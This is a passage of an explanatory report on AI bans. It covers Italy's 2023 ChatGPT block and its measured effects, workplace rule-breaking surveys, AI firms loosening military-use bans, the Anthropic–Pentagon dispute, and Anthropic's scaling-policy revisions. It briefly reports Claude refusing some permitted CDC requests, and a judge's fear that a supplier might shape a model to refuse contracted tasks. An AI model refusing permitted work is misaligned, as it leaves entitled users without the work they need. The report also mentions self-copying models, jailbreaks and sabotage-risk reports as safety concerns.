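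The Rome court that heard OpenAI's appeal annulled the fine in March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under EU data-protection law, a company with a single base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator there. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The court held that the case should then have moved to Ireland. It did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law (PPC Land, 2026), so the annulment is not evidence that the original block was unjustified.

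At the start of 2025 the authority restricted another chatbot, DeepSeek, after people had downloaded the app millions of times within days. It ordered the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek to limit their processing of Italian users' data (Garante (2026)). The restriction was still in force in March 2026, which Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) attributes to the companies' failure to engage with European data law. The Garante had let ChatGPT return after OpenAI offered changes. DeepSeek was popular too, so popularity alone was not enough to make the Garante back down.

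### Did software developers get less done?

Studies of the block mostly used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Italian developers made 100 changes to their code in the week before the block and 90 in the week after, while French developers went from 100 to 96. Some decline was normal because Easter was approaching. The estimated effect of the block is the Italian change minus the French one, −10 − (−4) = −6. This works only if the two countries would have moved in parallel without the block. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier weeks, but can't prove that they would have continued to after the block began.

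The method works well for developers because GitHub records the time of every public change to a project. The first results came out while ChatGPT was still blocked. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

That figure covers only software releases (finished versions that others can download) by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the block cut this by about 1.2 percentage points. Because releases are so rare, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of roughly a tenth to one of roughly nine-tenths. Coding activity did not fall significantly on the broader measures, and for users without an organisation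 it did not fall significantly on any measure.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which no longer finds an overall drop. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed developers for sixteen weeks and found an overall drop.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Bonabi and colleagues |
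| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | about 8,000 | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time studied after the block began | 5 working days | 4 working days | 8 weeks, including 4 after the return |
| All users | releases down about 50% for two days, in one group only | no significant change in output | output down 6.4% during the block |
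| Less experienced users | no significant change | about 10% more likely to be active in the first two days | output down 15.2% |

The last row is a flat contradiction. In one study beginners did better without ChatGPT, and in the other they did much worse.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to four days being a short time for software work. That cannot fully explain it, because their own estimate for the first week, which includes the same four days, is a fall of 7.9%, larger than their average for the month. Their estimates for the second and third weeks are close to zero.

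The choice of measure probably matters more. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much. A developer who went from ten changes a day to five would show a decline only on the second measure. The two teams also defined inexperienced developers differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky included everyone who opened an account in 2017 or later, about half their sample, while Bonabi and colleagues included only the newest quarter of theirs.

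Both findings about beginners need some caution. The rise in beginners' output became statistically weak when Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for having tested many outcomes at once. Other people also accepted a larger share of the beginners' proposed changes, and that result held up well. One possible reason is that early ChatGPT misled people who could not spot its mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

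Together, the studies suggest that the block reduced Italian developers' output only slightly, if at all, but they do not establish whether it helped or hurt beginners.

### How many people got round the block?

The simplest way around the block was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user in Milan appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 percentage points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected from the rest of the EU, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher. These points are on Google's relative scale of search interest, so they don't measure the share of Italians who looked for a VPN.

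Kreitmeir and Raschky had data on searches for VPNs but no daily figures on VPN use, so they also looked at Tor, a free network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several computers. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9% in Italy that week, while use of the ordinary ones hardly changed.

Searches for VPNs fell back within days, which could mean that people had found a way around the block or that they had given up.

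This evidence also weakens a check by Bonabi and colleagues, who repeated their analysis using only the first week of the ban. They assumed that few people would have set up a VPN by then, so they took the similar result as a sign that VPNs had not distorted their estimates. But interest in VPNs jumped that week. If many developers in the Italian group could still use ChatGPT, the true effect of losing it was larger than the estimate.

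Other evidence suggests a good deal of compliance. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran tests for AI-written text on the company reports that financial analysts write for investors. Signs of AI use by analysts based in Italy declined during the block. These analysts also issued fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies, and the effect was stronger among those whose earlier reports looked AI-assisted. Such tests make mistakes, but there is no obvious reason why those mistakes would change in Italy for exactly those weeks.

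Analysts may have been less able than programmers to get around the block, because many employers forbid VPNs on company computers, while a programmer working at home can install one in minutes. How well a block works therefore depends partly on rules that employers already enforce.

### Share prices

The earlier version of the analysts' paper became known for its result on companies' market value. Bertomeu and colleagues paired 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe and identified the industries whose work ChatGPT could most easily do or assist, such as information and professional services. During the block, Italian companies in those industries lost about 9% of their value relative to their European counterparts, after allowing for how other Italian companies had done. Smaller and younger companies also did worse than larger and older ones. The Italian market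 as a whole did not react significantly.

A loss of 9% is far too large to be the direct cost of four weeks without a chatbot. A company worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about half a per cent of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. So if the block caused the fall, investors must have been worried about something longer, such as years of strict regulation in Italy. Bertomeu and colleagues lean towards this reading because the shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. But the lack of recovery is also consistent with an unrelated problem at a few large Italian technology companies that spring. They could move the estimate because it gives larger companies more weight.

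Bertomeu and colleagues tested some rival explanations, for instance by checking that share prices in the same industries had not fallen when a rating agency lowered its outlook for Italy in 2022. The abstract of the published version focuses on analysts and market information and does not mention the fall in share prices.

Jeremy Bertomeu had by then publicly used the results to argue against the ban. In *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), he complains that the regulator acted "without any consultation of affected parties" and calls for careful analysis of costs and benefits. The studies measure only the costs, however. They don't estimate the value of the privacy that the Garante was trying to protect, or of the changes that OpenAI made for users elsewhere.

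### What four weeks in 2023 can show about today

ChatGPT had been out for only four months when Italy blocked it. Few people had reorganized their work around it, and developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a separate AI tool that completes code. A similar block today could disrupt work much more, because people rely on better systems for more of what they do. But blocking any single service could also be less disruptive, since users could switch to a rival within minutes or run a model on their own computer. We can't tell from the Italian figures which effect would be larger.

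They are also weak evidence about the effects of a permanent ban. During a short block, people can postpone a task or wait for the service to return, and Italians had reason to expect that it would. A permanent ban gives people time to find substitutes, and gives managers time to notice who has found them.

Researchers can also study a sudden loss of access through service outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study share trading, comparing each outage with the same five-minute slots on the five previous trading days. People cannot use a VPN to get around an outage, which removes one of the main problems with the Italian data. But outages involve no rule, so they cannot show whether people would obey one.

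### Asking people whether they break the rules

Researchers mostly have to rely on surveys to learn how people respond to AI bans at work. Many surveys, like Gallup's of teachers and Law360's of lawyers, count any use of AI, permitted or not. To measure unauthorised use, researchers must also establish whether the employer has a rule, whether the employee knows about it and whether the employee broke it. Surveys can report different results depending on how they handle each of these questions.

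Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 employees use AI and 240 of them have broken the company's policy. A report could accurately give the share of rule-breakers as 24% of employees or 40% of AI users. The wording of the question matters as much, since an employee who would say no to "Have you used a banned tool?" might say yes to "Have you ever used AI in a way that might go against company policy?" Hiding AI use is also different from breaking policy, because someone may hide permitted use to look more skilled.

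Self-reports can understate or overstate how many people break the rules on AI. Employees who fear for their jobs deny breaking them, especially if the employer runs the survey. Others don't know that they used AI, as may have happened to the British prosecutor who cited an invented case. Some people say they broke rules that don't exist. If the true share of rule-breakers is 40%, a quarter of them deny it and 5% of everyone else says yes by mistake, the survey result is 33%. People who enjoy technology may also be more willing to fill in an online questionnaire about it, which raises the figure. A company that sells monitoring software also benefits from a high number.

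An old trick reduces the fear of confessing. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell what a particular "yes" means. But if *y* is the share of people who say yes, the share who broke the rule is

*p* = 2*y* − 1,

so 65% saying yes implies that 30% broke it. The price is precision. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about twice as wide as for a direct question answered honestly. The method also fails if people don't trust it and say no regardless of the coin.

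Records of behaviour avoid some of these problems but have others. Hill Dickinson's network logs counted hits on chatbots, not the number of people using them, and such logs miss anything staff do on their own phones. The most convincing evidence combines records of what people did with what they admitted to, as when He and Bu compared estimates of AI-written text in papers with the tiny share of authors who disclosed using AI.

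### How rule-breaking changes the rule

Secret use reduces a ban's benefit, as in the cost model, and distorts what managers know. An employee who was not supposed to use AI will not report that it invented a figure, so the error looks like an ordinary slip or stays hidden. The time AI saves is hidden too, because the fast work looks like the employee's own. A manager may then wrongly believe that the office loses little by banning AI and that AI causes no trouble there. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA.

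When managers do find out, the discovery becomes an argument for dropping the rule. New York's schools chancellor made a mild form of this argument in March 2026, when he pointed out that young people were already using AI. In *Banning Disruptive Technologies is Likely Unpopular and Ineffective*, Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024) found that opinions of the Italian block were mostly negative and that users helped one another get round it.

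An unpopular ban can still be effective, though, as the results on Italian analysts suggest. The reason for a rule also remains when people break it. Client files are just as confidential after half the staff have pasted them into a chatbot. By the test for erosion, an organisation that lifts a ban only because people ignore it has let the rule erode, but replacing the ban with something that protects the files better is justified revision.

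### Partial obedience can still reduce harm

A ban that many people break may still be worth having. Suppose 80 of a firm's 100 employees would each paste client text into a public chatbot ten times a week, for a total of 800 pastes. Under a ban, 30 of them continue, but only five times a week each because they have to use their own phones. The total falls by 81%, to 150 risky pastes a week, even though 30% of the staff are breaking the rule.

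Each secret use may be more dangerous, since nobody checks it and it goes through a personal account. But in this example, it would have to be more than five times as dangerous to cancel the benefit.

How much a ban reduces harm depends on who obeys it. Suppose 50 careful employees using AI would together cause one serious error a month, and 50 careless ones would cause five. If only the careful half obeys the ban, use of AI falls by half but errors fall only from six to five. Partial obedience also does little good when a single breach does all the damage, as when one employee pastes the text of an unannounced merger agreement into a chatbot.

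"Better than nothing" is also a low standard if the firm has other choices. If it buys a secured tool that carries a tenth of the risk per paste, and all 800 pastes move there, the total risk equals that of 80 pastes into a public chatbot. That is about half of the risk that remained under the ban, and the staff keep the time they save. But if a quarter of the pastes stayed on the public chatbot out of habit, the total risk would equal that of 260 public pastes, and the ban would be safer. A firm that knows only how many employees break its rule cannot tell which of these situations it is in.

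## AI companies' bans on military use

AI companies also write rules for their customers, and several of the largest used to forbid at least some military uses of their models. Three of them changed those rules between January 2024 and February 2025:

| Company and date | Old rule | New rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No use for "military and warfare" | No use to harm people or to "develop or use weapons" |
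| Meta, November 2024 | No use of its Llama models for "military, warfare" or espionage | Same wording, with an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors |
| Google, February 2025 | No work on weapons, or on surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of excluded work, but a promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights |

OpenAI said it wanted a policy easier to read, and that some national security work fitted its mission. It was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with tools to protect open-source software. The old policy had banned weapons development separately, so the new one mainly allowed other military uses, such as summarising maintenance records.

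Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models and can't monitor how people use them. Days before Meta announced the exception to its ban on military use, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes. The ban mostly restrained people who respected Meta's licence, including American agencies. Meta argued that the United States and its allies would be safer if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world's standard.

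Google made its pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Even then, it said it would keep working with the military in other areas. When Google dropped the pledge, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited global competition for AI leadership and wrote that democracies should lead.

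Anthropic wrote separate terms to allow defence work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that American defence and intelligence agencies have used its model Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for Pentagon work had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy. They allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

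In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes the documents, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

A year later the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had once banned military applications but had "gradually reversed course" and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. This description fits OpenAI and Meta better than Google, whose pledge never covered all military work. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers share its concerns, but anyone can check the rule changes.

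### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's chatbot site. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

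Amodei considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. The American government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of the life of every person in the country. Amodei argued that the law did not yet account for this capability.

He wrote that autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was not reliable enough to control them. He had offered to work with the department on making it more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

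Better AI should therefore affect the two restrictions differently. It makes surveillance more powerful, which strengthens the reason for restricting it. The second restriction exists largely because AI is unreliable, so Anthropic would be justified in lifting it once AI was reliable enough and the oversight Amodei asked for existed. But his statement gives no error rate or test for deciding when AI is reliable enough. Anthropic could later lift the restriction under pressure and attribute the decision to technical progress, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

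Both restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the limits. The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate "without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD.

The two sides were largely arguing about who decides how the military uses a supplier's AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the case for the government, arguing that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business but shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of a tool on which missions depend. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. A commander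 in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a supplier's permission. Amodei accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

### The deadline and the penalties

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying the threats contradicted each other because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

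About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence.

The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interpreted it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. On the morning of 4 March, Michael had emailed Amodei new contract language and written, "I think we are very close here."

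Anthropic told the California court that the full penalties would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the penalties. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's actual losses were probably lower than it estimated, because it has a reason to give high estimates when suing over those losses, and the court suspended the penalties within a month.

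### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government could rely on two different laws. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticising it, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

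The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon instead. In April it declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a 2018 law on supply-chain security (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

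Anthropic cannot alter the installed model, but Katsas also worries about how the company will design the next one. Training affects what a model refuses to do. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and it could have the same worry about any supplier. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that description applies equally to rival models.

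On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work off Anthropic. Yet the National Security Agency, part of the same department, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

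### Why the narrow restriction held

Suppose a defence contract covers 100 uses worth $2 million each, and a company objects to two of them. The company gives up $200 million if it bans all military work, but only $4 million if it bans those two uses. The broad ban also blocks 98 uses the company does not object to, each of which is a good argument for an exception. OpenAI's old rule covered cyber defence as well as warfare, and the company cited cyber defence as its example when it changed the rule.

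A narrow restriction loses a company little revenue only if the customer will still buy the permitted uses. Once the Pentagon insisted on all 100 uses or none, refusing two would have cost Anthropic the full $200 million in this example, and the actual penalties put far more than the contract at risk. Under the cost model, we would expect Anthropic to have given in at that point.

Giving in would have had drawbacks too. Anthropic argued that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and in January Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Staff and customers would have noticed a retreat immediately. Anthropic may also have expected the courts to limit the damage from refusing, as one did within four weeks. We can't tell from a single refusal which of these reasons mattered most.

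The restriction also allowed most military uses. According to the Future of Life Institute, reporters pressed Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Requiring a human to make the final decision is a weak protection if that person has little time to check what the AI suggests.

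The Pentagon could still get AI after Anthropic refused, because OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival. If another company will supply the two uses Anthropic refused, Anthropic's restriction keeps it out of them but does little to protect the public.

### Revenue or the defence of democracies

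The companies may have loosened their bans to win military contracts. The timing fits, since the $200 million contracts came 18 months after OpenAI's change and five months after Google's. But these sums are modest for such companies, and Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The hope of larger contracts later may have mattered more than the first ones.

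The companies say that democracies need capable defences. If autocracies will arm themselves with AI whatever Western developers do, a developer that refuses to help its own government leaves it weaker and prevents little harm. People can sincerely believe this and also profit from it. But the argument predates 2024. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and OpenAI's policy still forbade military uses nearly two years later. Over those two years, the models became much more useful.

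Judging whether a ban has eroded doesn't require settling the company's motives, because a profitable change can still address the original concern. OpenAI had listed military uses among activities with a high risk of physical harm. Cyber defence and paperwork carry little of that risk, so allowing them is close to a justified revision. OpenAI didn't address that risk for uses between paperwork and weapons, such as analysing the intelligence that leads to a strike.

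Meta's licence also listed military uses among activities that risk death or injury. The exception Meta made depends on who the customer is rather than how dangerous the use is, so it doesn't address that risk and looks closer to an erosion of the ban. The Chinese researchers showed that the ban was easy to ignore, but this doesn't mean its purpose was mistaken.

The clearest case of a company weakening its ban is Google, which dropped its promise not to build weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. International competition makes that promise harder to keep without making weapons any less harmful. Google's leaders are entitled to change their moral view, and refusing to arm a democracy can also lead to deaths. But Hassabis and Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI, which does not explain why Google should no longer rule out building weapons.

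Anthropic's record is mixed. Loosening the terms for a vetted agency can be a justified revision if the agency's own legal duties and security serve the same purpose as the old limit. But in talks that began in 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining limits after the Pentagon demanded it. That looks like erosion unless those limits had already lost their purpose. The reasons Amodei had given for the two limits Anthropic kept still applied.

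## AI developers' promises to pause at dangerous capabilities

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready. That same day, Pete Hegseth set the company a deadline over military use of its models. Two days later, Anthropic refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which were much narrower than the promise it had dropped. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had made similar promises, with exceptions of their own. Later in 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their training anyway.

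### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards against theft and misuse. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research group GovAI, Anthropic's central promise was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic stated this less directly in its announcement, writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

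Anthropic hoped that the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other developers would copy it. It also expected the policy's highest levels to require protections that no company could achieve alone, such as preventing the best-equipped governments from stealing a model. It hoped that by the time models became that capable, the dangers would be obvious and governments would help.

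In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. The companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody can penalise them for breaking the promise. Several of the signatories' own frameworks also make an exception, absent from the Seoul text, for a company whose rivals press ahead.

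### Anthropic's revisions before 2026

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but made many of the details less specific. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 2026, lists the main changes. Anthropic replaced a fixed set of tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. If a model could copy itself and survive on its own, the policy would require further evaluation but no longer automatically require stronger safeguards.

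There were decent reasons for much of this, since tests go out of date quickly and a company that must repeat them every three months has little time to improve them. But some changes also brought the rule into line with what Anthropic had managed to do. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and that another round was not designed to establish the safety margin the first version required. The new version had a longer interval between evaluations and no fixed margin.

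In the same version, from October 2024, Anthropic added an escape clause that is missing from the changelog. The clause let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The new clause could apply to an ordinary competitor, whereas the first version had allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe.

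On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security requirements for ASL-3, a level it was about to apply for the first time. ASL-3 security had been required to stop all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". After the revision, it no longer had to stop any sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

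Anthropic argued that insiders added little to the danger. It said the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. If that is right, the requirement was stricter than its purpose demanded, and loosening it was justified. The timing is still awkward, because Anthropic reached this conclusion about a week before it would have had to meet the stricter standard. It also described the change as minor.

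### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a table that lists dangerous capabilities, what the company plans to do about each, and what it recommends that all developers do. The recommendations are much more demanding than the company's plans, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Main changes in version 3.0 |
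| --- | --- |
| Dropped | The promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards |
| Dropped | Security tiers above ASL-3 as a duty on Anthropic alone |
| Dropped | A written case on misalignment once a model can automate entry-level AI research |
| Kept | The existing ASL-3 safeguards, including filters against help with biological and chemical weapons |
| Kept | An officer responsible for the policy, and a channel for staff to report breaches |
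| Added | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| Added | A roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals |
| Added | Promises to delay that depend on what rivals do |

The risk reports partly make up for the loss of the written case, because they have to cover misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) spends about 60 pages on it, with a list of ways the argument could be wrong and a review by Claude itself.

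The roadmap has produced results too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company aimed to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of success when it set the goal, so it wasn't a token one. Still, if a company sets goals it believes it can reach, they will rarely delay a release.

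The promises to delay are narrower than the old pause commitment. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research, and only in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model or will soon have one can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match their safeguards and delay until it can.

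Neither situation looks likely. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a clear lead would be unusual. For the second situation, suppose Anthropic had five competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of making a strong case for safety. There would be only about a 33% chance that all five could, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence of it. If rivals are close behind and one of them is careless, the policy does not require Anthropic to delay, although that may be when the danger is greatest.

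Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In version 3.1, Anthropic states that it may pause even when no rule requires it to. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

Version 3.3 made the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons harder to reach in one way and easier in another. Before, a model reached it by giving significant help to a moderately resourced expert team. Now the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is a higher bar. But the weapon need only threaten consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old version required damage "far beyond" that. Judging which change matters more would take expertise in biology.

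### The argument that stopping alone does not help

Anthropic did not claim that its models had become less dangerous or that other safeguards had made the pause commitment unnecessary. It gave a collective-action argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The overall risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all developers do.
2. If one careful developer pauses, the others may carry on without strong safeguards.
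3. The careless developers would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.
4. Pausing alone could therefore make the world less safe.
5. So a developer should not promise to pause whatever others do.

The first step is hard to dispute, but the second is less certain, because a pause by a leading company might also alarm governments or let rivals slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, for example, a team cuts safety less when it faces less pressure from the teams behind it.

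The third step omits a benefit of pausing, which is that a leading company that stops also stops pushing its rivals to go faster. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead lets a company raise standards across the industry but "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's leading position encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He argues that this is a poor trade if the best available practices are still far from adequate. How much a developer would lose by pausing also depends on how much safety research needs the newest models, a question Anthropic does not settle.

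Someone can accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth. If pausing alone could sometimes make things worse, that is a reason for an exception, and Anthropic's policy had included one since October 2024, allowing weaker safeguards when a dangerous rival made a pause pointless. Yet in 2026 the company described the old policy as a commitment made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Version 3.0 removed the need to identify a rival that posed a serious risk, which the old clause had required, and the company acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

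### The temptation not to see the threshold

Another argument for the change is that a strict rule can discourage a company from admitting that a model has reached a threshold. If the company's tests are inconclusive and announcing that the model has reached the threshold would stop work for a year, everyone who judges the evidence has a reason to read it as falling just short. The company may then never apply the rule. A lighter duty would make it easier to report the evidence honestly.

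Anthropic's record shows that evidence of dangerous capabilities can be very unclear. In explaining version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, the company has a stronger model. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the lower AI-research threshold, but admitted that it was relying on more subjective judgements than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

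Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the safeguards for the higher levels in a way that "made compliance easy to achieve", but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Anthropic probably deserves some credit for this, even from critics of version 3.0, because an openly weaker promise is easier to argue about than a strong one with a secret loophole.

But this argument is weaker than it seems. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without being certain that its model needed them, so a binding rule did not stop it from acting on unclear evidence. Anthropic itself says those safeguards were affordable, though, and the temptation to avoid declaring a model dangerous grows with the cost of doing so. The promise to pause was meant for the expensive cases. Dropping it does make a developer more likely to acknowledge a danger,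 but the acknowledgement is less useful if the developer no longer has to pause.

### Was the policy ever binding?

After the rewrite, critics said that Anthropic's staff had for years described the policy as binding. The company replied that it had always intended the policy to be a "living document".

Anthropic's texts support the critics' account of what it promised. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The changelog for version 2.0 uses the word "commitment" in the same way. A reader would not have understood this as a forecast of what the company would find practical.

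Every version of the promise also let Anthropic amend it with the board's approval, which supports the company's position that it could change the promise. The promise could be both binding and open to change if each version bound the company until it published the next one. But this gives outsiders little protection, because the current rules let Anthropic publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Kydland and Prescott described a similar problem in economic policy, where a government that can revise its plans later may have reason to abandon them.

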